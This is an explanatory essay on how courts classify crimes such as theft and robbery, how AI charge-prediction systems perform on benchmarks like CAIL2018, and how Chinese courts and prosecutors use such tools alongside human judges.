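# Shared decision-making between AI and human judges in classifying crimes

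## What does it mean to classify a crime, and where does the judge have a choice?

Classifying a crime means deciding which offence in the criminal code, if any, a set of facts amounts to. Courts convict people of specific offences, such as theft, robbery or inflicting grievous bodily harm, and the offence limits the sentence and often determines which court hears the case. Computer programs can now propose an offence from a written account of the facts, so lawyers and computer scientists have begun to ask whether a program and a human judge should share this decision, and on what terms.

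Lawyers in continental Europe and the post-Soviet countries call the classification of a crime "criminal qualification". The Ukrainian criminal lawyer O. V. Us (2018), in *Stages (periods) of qualification of crimes*, traces the word "qualification" to the Latin for "quality" and "to do", so to qualify a thing is to assign it to a class. The term covers both comparing an act with the criminal code and the result, the article number recorded in the court's document. Volkov, Agildin and Seitkhozhin (2021), in *Importance of the principles of criminal law in the classification of crimes*, quote the Russian scholar V. N. Kudryavtsev's definition of qualification as "the establishment and legal consolidation of the exact correspondence" between the features of the act and those of the offence in the code. English-speaking lawyers do the same work but have no single name for it. *Problems of qualification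 of crimes committed using artificial intelligence* (Nikolaeva and Kabzhanov, 2026) addresses a different question, how to classify crimes that people commit by using AI.

### From the facts to a provision

Suppose a man pulls a phone from a woman's hand, and she falls and breaks her wrist. He says he thought the phone was his. English law is useful for analysing this case because its courts have ruled on some very similar ones.

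Classification starts with the facts that matter in law. Here they include how tightly she held the phone, whether his pull brought her down or she tripped afterwards, and what he had seen before he reached for it. Even the colour of the phone may matter, if he owns one that looks the same. Us points out that investigators often begin with few of these facts and learn the rest as they go, so an early classification is always provisional.

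The next step is to identify the candidate offences: theft, robbery, some offence of causing injury, or none. Each offence has elements, the conditions of conduct, result and state of mind that must all be met, and the court tests them one at a time. *Theft Act Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, explains that under the Theft Act 1968 a thief is someone who dishonestly takes over property that belongs to another person and intends that person to lose it for good. Most of these elements are easy to decide here. The man took the phone and meant to keep it. It "belonged" to the woman because she had possession of it, even if he turned out to own it. In 1971 an English court upheld the conviction of a man named Turner for stealing his own car from a garage that he had not paid for repairing it.

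Dishonesty is the hard element to decide. A person who believes he has a legal right to take the property is not acting dishonestly under the Act. If the man's story is true, he committed neither theft nor robbery, however much force he used, because robbery is stealing with force or the threat of force. The Court of Appeal said in a 2008 case, which the CPS quotes, that "the theft has to be there without the violence."

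In continental doctrine, the court applies the same test in a fixed order. In Us's account, it compares the act with the code four times, looking in turn at the interest the offence protects, the outward conduct, the person who acted, and that person's state of mind.

Then the court checks for justifications and excuses, such as self-defence, necessity or coercion. The man in the example offers none; he denies that one of the elements exists. He would be pleading coercion if he admitted all the elements but said that someone had threatened to hurt his child unless he took the phone. Around this point the court also confirms that the provision was in force on the day of the act, and asks whether the offence was complete or only attempted and whether anyone else took part.

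Overlapping offences need separating too. Every robbery contains a theft, so prosecutors treat theft as the fallback and do not seek a conviction for both. Under some codes, the broken wrist makes the offence a more serious form of robbery, while English prosecutors add a separate count for the injury. Here, "robbery with injury" covers both. Finally, the court names the exact provision, including the paragraph.

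| What the court finds | Classification |
|---|---|
| He believed he had a right to the phone | No property offence, though the injury may still be a crime |
| He knew it was hers and used no force on her | Theft |
| He knew it was hers and used force on her to get it | Robbery |
| He knew it was hers, and the force he used to get it broke her wrist | Robbery with injury |

Each row differs from the next in one disputed element: first his belief, then the force, then the cause of the fracture. Timing can also matter, because force used after a theft is complete does not make it a robbery. If she fell while chasing him down the street, the theft may already have been over. The CPS notes that English courts decline to define exactly when a theft ends and leave that to the jury.

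### Where the judge has a choice

Judicial discretion is the freedom the law leaves a judge to choose between several defensible answers. In classifying crimes, much of it comes from open-textured terms, legal words that the text does not define precisely enough to settle every case. One example is "force", which the Theft Act does not define. The older Larceny Act used "violence", and Parliament changed the word on the advice of a law reform committee. The committee said in its report that merely snatching a handbag from an unresisting owner should not count as force, but it did not put this into the draft bill, and the courts have since decided otherwise.

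Three cases show how judges have applied the word "force" in robbery. In 1977 the Court of Appeal upheld a robbery conviction where two men had nudged a sailor off balance while a third took his wallet. In 1987 it upheld another where a man had wrenched a shopping basket out of a woman's grasp without touching her. In *RP & Ors v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), one of three juveniles had snatched a lit cigarette from between a woman's fingers, and magistrates had convicted all three of robbery. In the High Court, Mr Justice Mitting thought this was no more a use of force on her person than picking her pocket would have been, and he replaced the robbery convictions with convictions for theft.

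The case closest to the phone example is the Court of Appeal's *R v Martins* (2021). A man named Dewan was holding a phone and a bunch of keys when, he said, Joseph Martins "just snatched those items". Dewan then blocked the gate, and fell and broke his leg in the struggle that followed. The prosecution first argued that this struggle was the force that made the theft a robbery. The trial judge did not allow that argument, so the prosecution relied on the snatch instead. The defence objected that nobody had asked Dewan how he was holding the items. The jury convicted Martins, and the Court of Appeal upheld the verdict. It reasoned that a person carrying a phone and keys grips them so that they do not fall, and that pulling them from that grip can be force on the person.

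The word "snatch" appears in both cases, but the classifications differ. The Court of Appeal said expressly that the word does not always imply force. It also conceded that this was not a strong case of robbery at the close of the prosecution evidence, and held only that a jury could properly find force. Another jury could have heard the same evidence and settled on theft without making a mistake of law. This is a fairly pure form of discretion, though here jurors exercise it, not a judge. The textbook *Smith's Law of Theft*, which Mitting quoted with approval, favours a rule of law on whether a nudge is force, instead of leaving the question to juries.

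Us, by contrast, treats the correct classification as the only possible one, which the judge finds rather than chooses. The two positions are probably closer than they look, because Us also says that the court applies the milder provision when nobody can resolve a doubt. Courts would have little need of that rule if the code always yielded one answer.

Intent also leaves room for judgement, about the evidence rather than the meaning of a statute, and that judgement decides the classification. Nobody can observe what the man believed about the phone, so the court has to infer it. Under the English test for dishonesty, from a 2017 Supreme Court case about a casino, the court or jury settles what the defendant actually knew or believed, then asks whether his conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. An identical phone forgotten in his coat would help him a good deal,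 but evidence that he ran away would not. The court also has to infer whether a defendant intended to deprive the owner permanently. A driver who takes a car usually means to abandon it later, and prosecutors normally charge the lesser offence of taking without consent, but changed number plates point to theft.

The remaining source of choice is overlap between offences. Much conduct is both theft and fraud in English law. The CPS tells prosecutors to charge theft where someone took a thing without permission, and usually fraud where they tricked the owner into handing it over, partly because the case is then easier to present. Volkov, Agildin and Seitkhozhin give a harder example from Russia, where forging a document can fall under both the Criminal Code and the Code of Administrative Offences. One Russian scholar would always treat it as a crime, arguing that criminal wrongfulness absorbs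 the lesser kinds. Volkov, Agildin and Seitkhozhin find this argument unconvincing, and it is hard to reconcile with the rule that if doubt remains, the milder law applies.

In other cases the judge has no choice. English law treats shoplifting as "low-value" when the goods are worth no more than £200, so the classification depends only on their value. Similarly, if a court accepts that a man who took a phone believed he had a right to it, it cannot call the taking theft just because he was rough.

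The ban on analogy sets an outer limit on the judge's choice. A court may not extend a criminal provision to similar conduct that it does not cover if doing so would harm the defendant. *Us* states a closely related rule that courts should not read a criminal provision broadly unless the broad reading helps the accused. English theft law provides an example of this kind of restraint. A motorist who fills his tank and only then decides not to pay is not a thief, because the petrol was already his when he became dishonest. The courts refused to call this theft, although he had behaved much as a thief does, and in 1978 Parliament created a new offence of making off without payment.

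The line between reading a word broadly and reasoning by analogy can be hard to draw. Counting a tug on a handbag as "force on any person" went beyond what the reform committee had in mind, but the wording allows it. In *Martins*, the Court of Appeal gave an example that the wording cannot cover, an opportunist who grabs a banknote as one person passes it to another.

### What classification is not

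Karsai (2024), in *The Use of Algorithms to Support Judicial Decision-Making in Criminal Matters*, divides a criminal trial into separate decisions, including interpreting the law, finding the facts, applying the law to those facts (which continental lawyers call "subsumption"), reaching the verdict and fixing the sentence. Classifying a crime is mainly subsumption, but it also involves interpreting the law. In *Governing adjudication with AI*, Choi and Oh (2026) similarly separate guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence in South Korea. They argue that anyone who builds a system to predict judgments makes a legal decision in choosing which of these it predicts.

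*Martins* illustrates the differences. Martins and his friend each swore that the other had taken the phone, and who took it was a question of fact. Whether taking it from Dewan's grip amounted to robbery or theft was a question of classification. Guilt depended on whether the evidence proved every element against a particular defendant, and the jury convicted Martins but acquitted his friend. The offence also sets the maximum sentence, but leaves a wide range below it. Theft carries at most seven years and robbery at most life, but the Sentencing Council's *Robbery* guideline for street robbery ranges from a community order to 12 years in custody, so a robber can receive a lighter sentence than a thief.

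In practice the decisions overlap, and whoever writes the summary of the facts has often done part of the classifying. Karsai cites the German author S. Tober for the point that someone has to put the facts into words, and does so with the legal provision already in mind. The magistrates in the cigarette case reasoned this way when they took the victim's word "snatch" as a sign of force.

### Who classifies, and when

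Several people classify the same event, on different standards of proof and for different purposes, starting with the police. Under Home Office (2010) counting rules, officers in England and Wales decide whether a report amounts to a crime on the balance of probabilities, and they usually take the victim's word. Police also use shortcuts. The Police Service of Northern Ireland's *Theft and Burglary* (2023) says that "theft from the person" does not involve weapons or injury, so a broken wrist would point an officer away from that heading. The statute's test, however, is force, and it does not mention injury. *Business Crime Classifications*, a guide from Britain's National Business Crime Centre, says that if a burglar uses force in order to steal, the incident should be recorded as robbery.

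The prosecutor or the police then choose a charge, which need not match the offence the police recorded. British government guidance, *Alternate offence for retail robbery*, describes a shoplifter who shoves a security guard on his way out with two shirts. The police record a robbery but charge only theft, because the guard does not want to pursue the shove, the force was slight and the shirts were cheap.

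The judge's role in classifying a crime at trial differs between common-law and civil-law countries. In common-law countries such as England, the prosecutor chooses the charge and the court mostly works within it. The judge's part in the classification can be quite small. In a jury trial for robbery, for example, the judge decides whether the evidence, at its strongest for the prosecution, would allow a jury to find force, and the jury decides whether there was any. The jury can sometimes choose a lesser offence, as when it rejects theft of a car and convicts of taking it without consent. In less serious cases, magistrates do all of this without a jury. Civil-law judges generally have a larger role, since they give written reasons for the provision they apply and in many countries may replace the one the prosecutor chose.

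That replacement is called reclassification, where a court changes the offence charged to another that fits the same facts. Lawyers in Ukraine also use the word for changes made by prosecutors, and Us notes that the classification of a single act can change more than twice. A Ukrainian prosecutor who learns new facts during the trial may file a new indictment. The defence has a right to notice of the change, and the court adjourns to give it time to prepare. Appeal courts also reclassify, as Mitting did with the cigarette. Ukraine's highest appeal court may not itself change a conviction to a more serious offence. It can set a judgment aside so that a provision on a more serious offence may apply, but only if the prosecutor or the victim has appealed on that ground.

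### What a shared decision is

A decision is shared when the AI's output has a fixed place in the procedure and a human judge remains responsible for the result. A judge who privately consults a chatbot has not shared the decision in this sense, because no rule sets when the answer comes, who sees it or what the judge must do about it. The definition also excludes a system whose answer takes effect without a judge.

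In an early proposal from Ukraine, *Automation of Judicial Decision-Making upon Criminal Offense Classification and Sentencing* (Shepitko, 2019) described a judge's "automated workstation" that would check step by step for the features of an offence, compare the case with settled court practice and draft a decision. The judge could accept one of the system's versions, or correct it and give reasons for the change. Shepitko hoped the system would save time and reduce errors and corruption. He also welcomed the prospect of narrowing judicial discretion, an aim of Ukraine's criminal law reform at the time, though others think that discretion is worth keeping.

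The proposal assumes a judge who classifies the crime and writes reasons. In an English jury trial, the jury decides whether a word like "force" fits the facts, and it gives no reasons. So a judge and an AI could share only the preliminary ruling on whether the evidence can support the charge. A program could have more influence earlier, when the prosecutor chooses between theft and robbery, but it would then be helping the prosecutor rather than sharing a decision with a judge.

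## How does an AI system classify a crime, and how often is it right?

Charge prediction is the task of naming the offence from a written description of the facts. It is part of legal judgment prediction, which also includes predicting the provision applied and the sentence. Most recent research uses Chinese criminal judgments published on an official website. On the usual tests, the better systems name the right charge in about nine cases out of ten. But these tests are much easier than a judge's work, because a court has already established the facts given to the system.

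### What goes in and what comes out

The program usually receives a few hundred Chinese characters describing what happened. For the phone case, the description might read, "The defendant came up behind the victim in the street, pulled a phone from her hand and ran. She fell and broke her wrist." The program then picks one charge from a list, often of about 200. Chinese law has a separate offence of snatching, so here the program would have to choose between at least theft, snatching and robbery.

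Researchers take both the input text and the correct answer from finished judgments. In *MultiJustice*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) searched each judgment for stock phrases such as "Upon trial, it was found", which introduces the court's account of the facts, and "This court believes", which introduces its legal reasoning. They used the account of the facts as the input and the charge in the final part of the judgment as the correct answer. They also masked any words in the facts that exactly matched the name of a charge, because a program could otherwise copy them.

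The CAIL2018 dataset, named after the 2018 Chinese AI and Law Challenge, set this pattern. According to Wang and colleagues, it contains about 2.7 million cases and 202 charges, and every case has one defendant and one charge. Researchers first tested simple text classifiers on it, some of which did little more than weigh how often each word appeared. They still test new models on samples of it, so many published scores cover only cases with one defendant and one charge.

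A program can do well on one part of a judgment and badly on another. Choi and Oh separate three targets of prediction, which are guilt, provision and sentence. Charge prediction is closest to predicting the provision, because in Chinese law the charge is the name of an offence and the provision is its article in the code. CAIL2018 covers the provision and the sentence, but it cannot be used to test predictions of guilt, because prosecutors had already decided to bring all its cases to court and Chinese courts almost never acquit.

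### How the program chooses

A text classifier learns from thousands of descriptions of past cases, each labeled with the correct charge. Training adjusts the classifier's weights until, for example, wording typical of robbery cases raises the score for robbery. For a new case, it computes a score for every possible charge and returns the one with the highest score, without giving reasons.

A classifier trained on past cases is still hard to beat. Yang, Deng and Dou (2025), in *GLARE*, trained BERT, an early and fairly small language model, on about 100,000 cases from CAIL2018 and tested it on 1,000 others, spread evenly across the charges. BERT named the right charge in 85.8% of them. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, was right in 84.8% without special training. But classifiers canrely on any detail that often appears with a charge, even if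 it is legally irrelevant. Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*, cite earlier work in which small changes to punctuation altered leading models' predictions.

Other systems look up legal material before they answer. In *LegalGraphRAG* (2026), a language model first lists every charge to which it gives a probability above 30%, and that list guides the search. The list could omit the right charge, so for each candidate, Yang and colleagues' program adds the most similar charges from the same chapter of the criminal code and from other chapters, as well as the charges that most often occur alongside it in past cases. The program then fetches five similar cases, each with an explanation of why the charge fitted and the alternatives did not. If it still lacks information, such as the sum at which an offence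 becomes more serious, it searches the web.

With these additions, a mid-sized reasoning model called QwQ-32B rose from 82.5% to 89.7% on the same 1,000 cases. Most of the gain came from the past cases. When Yang and colleagues removed them, accuracy fell to 80.0%, while removing either the longer list or the web search lowered it by only 0.1 points. Adding five similar cases with their charges, but no explanations, was enough to reach 89.4%. So the program's work on ordinary cases was probably closer to matching than to legal analysis. A language model that had been given the charges wrote the explanations afterwards, so they are not the courts' own reasoning.

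Other systems work through the elements of an offence, as the lawyers in the previous section do. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) describes a program that first identifies who acted, against whom or what, what they did and what they had in mind. It then checks whether the act meets the elements of a crime, whether something such as self-defence justifies it, and whether the person can be held responsible. If any check favours the defendant, the program stops and acquits. In the phone case, it should acquit at the first check because the man believed the phone was his. However, the program decides only between guilty and not guilty, not between theft and robbery.

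Liang and colleagues combine the elements of a crime with a classifier. Their program collects words from case descriptions, and a language model keeps those relevant to an element and discards names, places and dates. A statistical procedure then compares cases that are otherwise alike to estimate how strongly each remaining factor favours one charge over another. They train the classifier to give most attention to the factors with the strongest estimated effect. They call the method causal, but the estimates come entirely from past judgments, so a factor that courts wrongly relied on would also appear to be a cause.

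### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the program gives the right answer. A bad program can still have high accuracy when one offence is much more common than the others. If 90 of 100 cases are theft and 10 are robbery, a program that labels every case as theft is 90% accurate but never identifies a robbery.

Macro-F1 exposes this. It starts from two figures for each charge. Precision is the share of the program's "theft" answers that are right, here 90 out of 100, or 0.9. Recall is the share of actual thefts that it found, here all of them, or 1. The F1 score combines the two:

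F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For theft, that gives 1.8 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.95. For robbery, the score is 0 because the program found no robberies. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the scores for each charge, here about 0.47.

Another program might get 80 of the 90 thefts and 8 of the 10 robberies right, and mistake the rest for the other crime. Its accuracy is lower, at 88%, but its macro-F1 is about 0.75. Most judges would surely prefer it. Its score for robbery alone is still only 0.57, because the 10 thefts it wrongly called robbery outnumber the 8 robberies it found. A rare charge can score badly even when the program finds most of its cases, because the many cases involving other charges create many chances for a false alarm.

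### Charges that are easy to confuse

Accuracy matters most on similar offences, because a judge needs little help with a plain shoplifting case. Liang and colleagues tested their method on about 30,000 cases from CAIL2018, in five groups of charges that lawyers find hard to tell apart, such as fraud and extortion. It classified 89.3% of them correctly. The best ordinary classifier, a version of BERT, reached 88.8%, so analysing causes improved accuracy by only half a percentage point. The method did best on fraud and extortion, at 93.8%, and worst on "violent acquisition", at 84.9%, the group that presumably includes phone snatching.

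The general-purpose language models in the same comparison did much worse. Qwen3-14B, which had no training on the task, scored 68.0%. It is a small model, and much stronger ones were available by 2026, so its score is weak evidence of what language models can do.

Yang and colleagues ran a separate test on difficult charges, meaning rare ones with fewer than 100 cases and confusable ones such as robbery and snatching. The explained precedents helped with these charges. QwQ-32B was right in 78.4% of the cases by itself, 84.6% with plain past cases and 90.7% with the full system. Macro-F1 rose from 57.0 to 75.7 on a scale of 100. The gap between 90.7 and 75.7 suggests that the remaining errors were concentrated in a few charges that the program still usually got wrong.

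*The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several stronger models released since that study on 4,000 CAIL2018 cases, without retrieval. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best macro-F1, 0.84, and GPT-5.4 had the worst of the five large commercial models, 0.68. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.82 in the 2025 study, and its successor DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.81 in this one. The two studies used different samples, so this comparison doesn't show that progress has stopped, but a newer general model is clearly not enough to solve charge prediction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since these tests.

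### Several defendants or several charges

CAIL2018 leaves out cases with more than one defendant or charge, although they are common in court. *Martins*, for example, had two defendants, friends who blamed each other. Wang and colleagues collected 20,000 Chinese judgments in four equal groups: one defendant with one charge, one defendant with several charges, several defendants with one charge, and several defendants with several charges. They trained five models on each group and tested them on 500 further cases.

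InternLM2, the strongest of the five, was right in 84.6% of the simplest cases and in 56.2% of those with several defendants and several charges. The accuracy of Lawformer, a model built for long Chinese legal documents, fell from 81.4% to 34.8%. These figures overstate the decline, because accuracy here seems to require every charge in the case to be right. On F1, which gives credit for getting some of the charges right, InternLM2 fell only from 85.3 to 80.8. A partly correct list of charges could still lead to a conviction for the wrong offence, but a judge might find it useful as a draft to check.

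All five models were already old in 2025. Yang and colleagues tested their newer system on cases with nearly four defendants on average. On the difficult charges, it was right in 76.0% of these cases, compared with 90.7% of cases with a single defendant. The drop is smaller than Lawformer's, though the datasets are different. Keeping track of which defendant did what still seems to be a weakness.

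### Finding that there was no crime

Most research skips the question of whether any offence fits the facts. Lu and colleagues report that Chinese courts have acquitted fewer than 0.1% of defendants in public prosecutions since 2010. A program trained on those courts' judgments therefore has almost no acquittals to learn from. It also learns from accounts of the facts written to support a conviction.

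Jeong and Lee ran their tests on 3,412 real judgments from South Korean criminal courts, including acquittals. One earlier system, which had been trained on invented cases of innocent defendants to correct a bias toward guilty verdicts, still found 82.9% of the innocent defendants guilty. Jeong and Lee suspect it had learned to recognize artificial cues in the invented cases.

One proposed remedy for wrongful findings of guilt is to have a second copy of the language model play a defence lawyer. After each step of the analysis (elements, justification, responsibility), the second copy argues for the defendant and the first copy reconsiders. With Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, the share of innocent defendants found guilty fell from 84.5% to 16.7%, but the share of guilty defendants acquitted rose from 10.0% to 31.3%.

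The program probably did not analyse the cases any better. Jeong and Lee acknowledge that the lawyer acts as a counterweight and does not improve the reasoning. With another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the lawyer instead increased wrongful findings of guilt from 36.7% to 46.4%. The program also often acquitted for the wrong reason, scoring only 0.47 for naming the right ground. Jeong and Lee defend the extra acquittals by arguing that a court can correct a false acquittal but cannot undo a false conviction. That argument is stronger in countries where prosecutors can appeal against an acquittal.

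The lawyer helped larger commercial models less. It reduced wrongful findings of guilt from 59.7% to 58.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 76.8% to 62.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both were cheaper models that their makers have long since replaced.

Lu and colleagues tested newer models on 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors. The models had to predict which of four outcomes the prosecutor chose. The prosecutor could bring charges, drop the case for lack of evidence, drop it because the law excluded liability (as with self-defence or a suspect who was too young), or find that the suspect committed a crime but excuse them from punishment. The second column below gives macro-F1 for naming one of about 200 charges in CAIL2018, and the third gives it for these four outcomes.

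| Model | Charge | Prosecutor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Every model did worse when choosing from four options than from 200. The models performed fairly well when evidence was missing. The best score for recognising that the law excluded liability, a question of classification, was 0.61. The best score for excusing a guilty suspect, which is a matter of discretion, was 0.58.

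Part of the problem is rarity, as in the robbery example above. Most of the published decisions were to prosecute, so a few false alarms greatly lower the scores for the other outcomes. When Lu and colleagues used 100 cases split evenly between the four outcomes, Gemini's macro-F1 rose to about 0.80. But prosecutors do not receive evenly split cases, and too many false alarms are a nuisance in practice, whatever their cause.

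Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and GPT-5.4 did worst at its highest reasoning setting. Lu and colleagues trained a small model further, rewarding it for each correct answer and giving it extra examples of cases that prosecutors had dropped for lack of evidence. The model then answered "insufficient evidence" far more often. It found 91% of such cases, up from 24%, but only 8% of its "insufficient evidence" answers were right.

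### Writing the whole judgment

In the newest benchmark, *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), nine models received the opening parts of real Chinese judgments and wrote the court's reasoning and ruling, rather than only a charge. Of the 3,462 cases, 1,022 were criminal. Another language model extracted the charge, provisions and penalties from each draft, and a fixed formula scored them from 0 to 1 against the real judgment.

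| Model | Charge | Provisions | Prison term | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| LegalOne (a small legal model) | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Grok-4 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

GPT-5.4 scored only 0.68 on charges in the test by Lu and colleagues, well below the figures above. The two studies calculate their scores differently, and rare charges weigh more heavily in the lower figure. The opening parts of a judgment also include a "Background" section, which summarises the charges raised at the start of the case. A model could repeat the prosecutor's charge from there, which would explain at least some of the gap.

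A judge also knows the prosecutor's charge, so including it is realistic. But the model may then have scored highly just by agreeing with the prosecutor, and a court gains little from a second opinion that repeats the charge. Testing the models only on cases in which the court reclassified the offence would be more useful, but Hu and colleagues do not report those cases separately.

The score for provisions is lower partly because it measures more than the choice of offence. The model has to cite the same articles as the court, and the judgments in the benchmark cite between four and five on average, presumably including articles on sentencing as well as the one that defines the offence. The score also compares only article numbers, so an answer with the right article on robbery but the wrong paragraph would still count as correct, although the paragraph can determine whether a broken wrist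 makes the offence more serious.

Predicting the sentence is a separate task, on which Gemini scored 0.79. A prediction of eight months where the court gave ten would score 0.8, so Gemini's prison terms were typically off by about a fifth. Yang and colleagues left sentencing out of their study because they considered it too subjective for current models.

### Where the facts and the answers come from

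Nearly all these tests use facts that a court wrote down after deciding the case. In the phone case, a judge who had decided on robbery might write that the man "wrenched the phone from her grip", while one who had decided to acquit would mention the identical phone in his coat. Either description would already contain most of the classification. A program working on a live case would have to classify the crime from her statement, his statement and perhaps some blurred camera footage, before anyone had decided whom to believe.

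Computer scientists call it "leakage" when a program is given information that reveals the answer it is supposed to predict. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) describes a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 did so, and many of the others had given the program text from the final judgment. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) makes the same criticism in a study of British employment tribunals, which do not try crimes. It also cautions that a lower score on documents from before the decision is not necessarily a more accurate measure of the program's ability. The score may fall because the program no longer has text that reveals the outcome, or because the documents left out facts that the court later heard.

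Researchers can remove the most obvious clues to the answer. Lu and colleagues had two legal experts delete statements such as an assurance that the evidence was sufficient, which would have ruled out one of the four answers. The experts also added details to some cases whose facts were too thin to support the prosecutor's decision. They kept these additions to a minimum but knew the answer when they wrote them.

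Starting from raw evidence is harder still. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) tested whether language models could work out the facts of Chinese cases from lists of evidence. The models did poorly when the evidence conflicted, and the amount and order of the evidence also affected their answers. The study included no criminal cases, took its evidence from summaries in judgments, and used models that are now old. Most contested criminal trials center on conflicting evidence, so the lack of a similar test on criminal cases is a serious gap.

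A model's training data may also have included the answers, because the judgments are public and companies train language models on enormous amounts of public text. Hu and colleagues admit that they cannot tell whether the training data included their cases, especially for models whose makers do not disclose it.

A program is marked correct when it agrees with the court, even if the court was wrong. If a dataset had included the magistrates' decision in the cigarette case, the correct answer would have been recorded as "robbery", and a program that answered "theft", as the High Court did, would have been marked wrong. Wang and colleagues used only first-instance judgments, so a conviction that an appeal court later reclassified would presumably keep its old label. In *Martins*, the law allowed a jury to settle on either offence, but a dataset would record only one.

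When a program disagrees with the court in 10% of cases, the court may be wrong in some of them, and others may be open questions. The usual accuracy score counts every disagreement as the program's error, so lawyers would have to read the disputed cases to find out who was right. Some researchers now test models on finding errors in judgments, as in *AR-BENCH* (2026).

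## Where is AI already used to classify crimes, and who decides there?

China has gone furthest in using AI to classify crimes. Programs there recommend a legal provision to judges and prosecutors, and a human signs the result. Russia began testing language models in its courts in 2026, mostly for search and clerical work, and South Korea has adopted a plan. Most of these tools check evidence, suggest sentences or draft documents, and classify the offence only as part of that work, so researchers have mostly measured their effect on sentences and detention.

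### Shanghai's 206 System

The best-known Chinese example is Shanghai's Intelligent Auxiliary System of Criminal Case Handling, or 206 System. The Shanghai High People's Court developed it with the technology company iFlyTek, according to *China*, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's survey of AI in Chinese criminal justice. More than 400 officials from the courts, the police and the procuratorate (the prosecution service) advised about 300 of the company's staff on the legal standards to build into the software.

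The project began with software that checks whether a case file contains each required item of evidence. Official media said it would prevent wrong decisions caused by weak or illegal evidence, poor examination of evidence and differences between officials. In 2019 a Shanghai police officer went further and said it made it impossible for the police to create false evidence or leave evidence out. A checklist cannot do that, because it can show that a file has no statement from the victim but not that a statement in the file is untrue.

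The system's current, fourth version also analyses the facts, identifies legal issues, recommends the applicable law and suggests a sentence. Recommending the applicable law comes closest to classification. In the phone case, the program would have to point to the article on theft, snatching or robbery. Guo and Yang (2025), in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System*, class the Shanghai system as "decision support", in which the AI offers options and the judge either confirms one or writes a different decision. The judge signs the judgment and has no duty to follow the program.

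Wu and Lin's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* provides the most useful independent evidence, drawing on fieldwork and data from Shanghai's procuratorate. Cases took 23% less time when prosecutors used the system. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with its help, compared with 65.6% of those made without it.

Neither figure shows that the system was right, and neither concerns the choice of offence. If prosecutors used it more often in simple cases, some of those cases would have gone faster without it. The system also suggests sentences to judges, so a prosecutor and a judge may agree partly because both consulted it.

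Wu and Lin also found that prosecutors who saw the recommended sentence first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the case called for a different one. Nobody seems to have tested whether a recommended offence has the same effect. A prosecutor can take a few months off a recommended sentence but can't choose an offence halfway between theft and robbery. That could make a recommended offence harder to reject, or it could make the prosecutor stop and think.

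### Drafts, statutes and similar cases

Courts in Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, give the program a larger role. According to Guo and Yang, in clear and simple cases it extracts the information and writes the judgment, which the judge only has to confirm. The judge can change this draft, which already includes the classification. This is probably the closest China comes to shared decision-making. Guo and Yang consider it more efficient than Shanghai's arrangement but say it partly undermines the judge's autonomy. They know of no Chinese system that decides cases without a judge.

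Prosecutors have tools that come closer to classifying crimes than most AI systems used in courts. In April 2025, the procuratorates of Anhui province launched a system with ten functions, including reviewing the case file, detecting inconsistencies and recommending statutes. According to official reports, prosecutors have used it in thousands of criminal cases and it greatly reduces review time. These reports give the developers' account, and faster review is not necessarily more accurate.

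Prosecutors in Guizhou province have a system whose developers modelled each type of crime from its legal elements, so that prosecutors across the province would apply the same legal standards. The system also helps them reconstruct the facts. Guo and Yang say it guides prosecutors, whereas a system in Jiangsu province mainly takes over repetitive work, and they warn that the Guizhou system may influence how prosecutors see the facts. In the phone case, for example, a prosecutor looking at the model of robbery may read "he snatched it" as meeting the element of force.

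| System | What it produces | Who uses it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206 System, Shanghai | Evidence checks, applicable law, similar cases, suggested sentence | Prosecutors and judges | They may accept or ignore the suggestions |
| Suzhou courts | Draft judgment in simple cases | Judges | The judge confirms or changes the draft |
| Anhui procuratorates | Applicable law, inconsistencies, draft documents | Prosecutors | The prosecutor decides on the charge |
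| Guizhou procuratorates | Standard model of each offence, analysis of the facts | Prosecutors | The prosecutor decides on the charge |

Judges also use programs that find similar cases. One, at the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, automatically suggests relevant past decisions. Another, Faxin Zhitui, used by the High People's Court of Inner Mongolia, extracts the basic facts from a file and returns similar cases, relevant provisions and any other cases involving the same parties. Both programs can influence the classification without naming an offence. If nine of the ten cases on the list are robberies, the judge has in effect received a recommendation to classify the case as robbery. The list also depends on how the facts are worded, so "snatched from her hand" and "wrenched from her grip" may bring up different precedents.

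### Deviation warnings in practice

A deviation warning alerts a judge that a draft departs from the outcome of similar past cases. The High People's Court of Jiangsu province has a platform that issues these warnings for sentences. As the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice explains, it processes the case file, predicts a sentence and calculates how far the actual sentence departs from the prediction. If the gap exceeds a fixed threshold, the platform issues a warning. For example, if it predicts three years and the judge chooses two, the gap is a third of the prediction, which would trigger a warning at a threshold of 30% but not at 40%.

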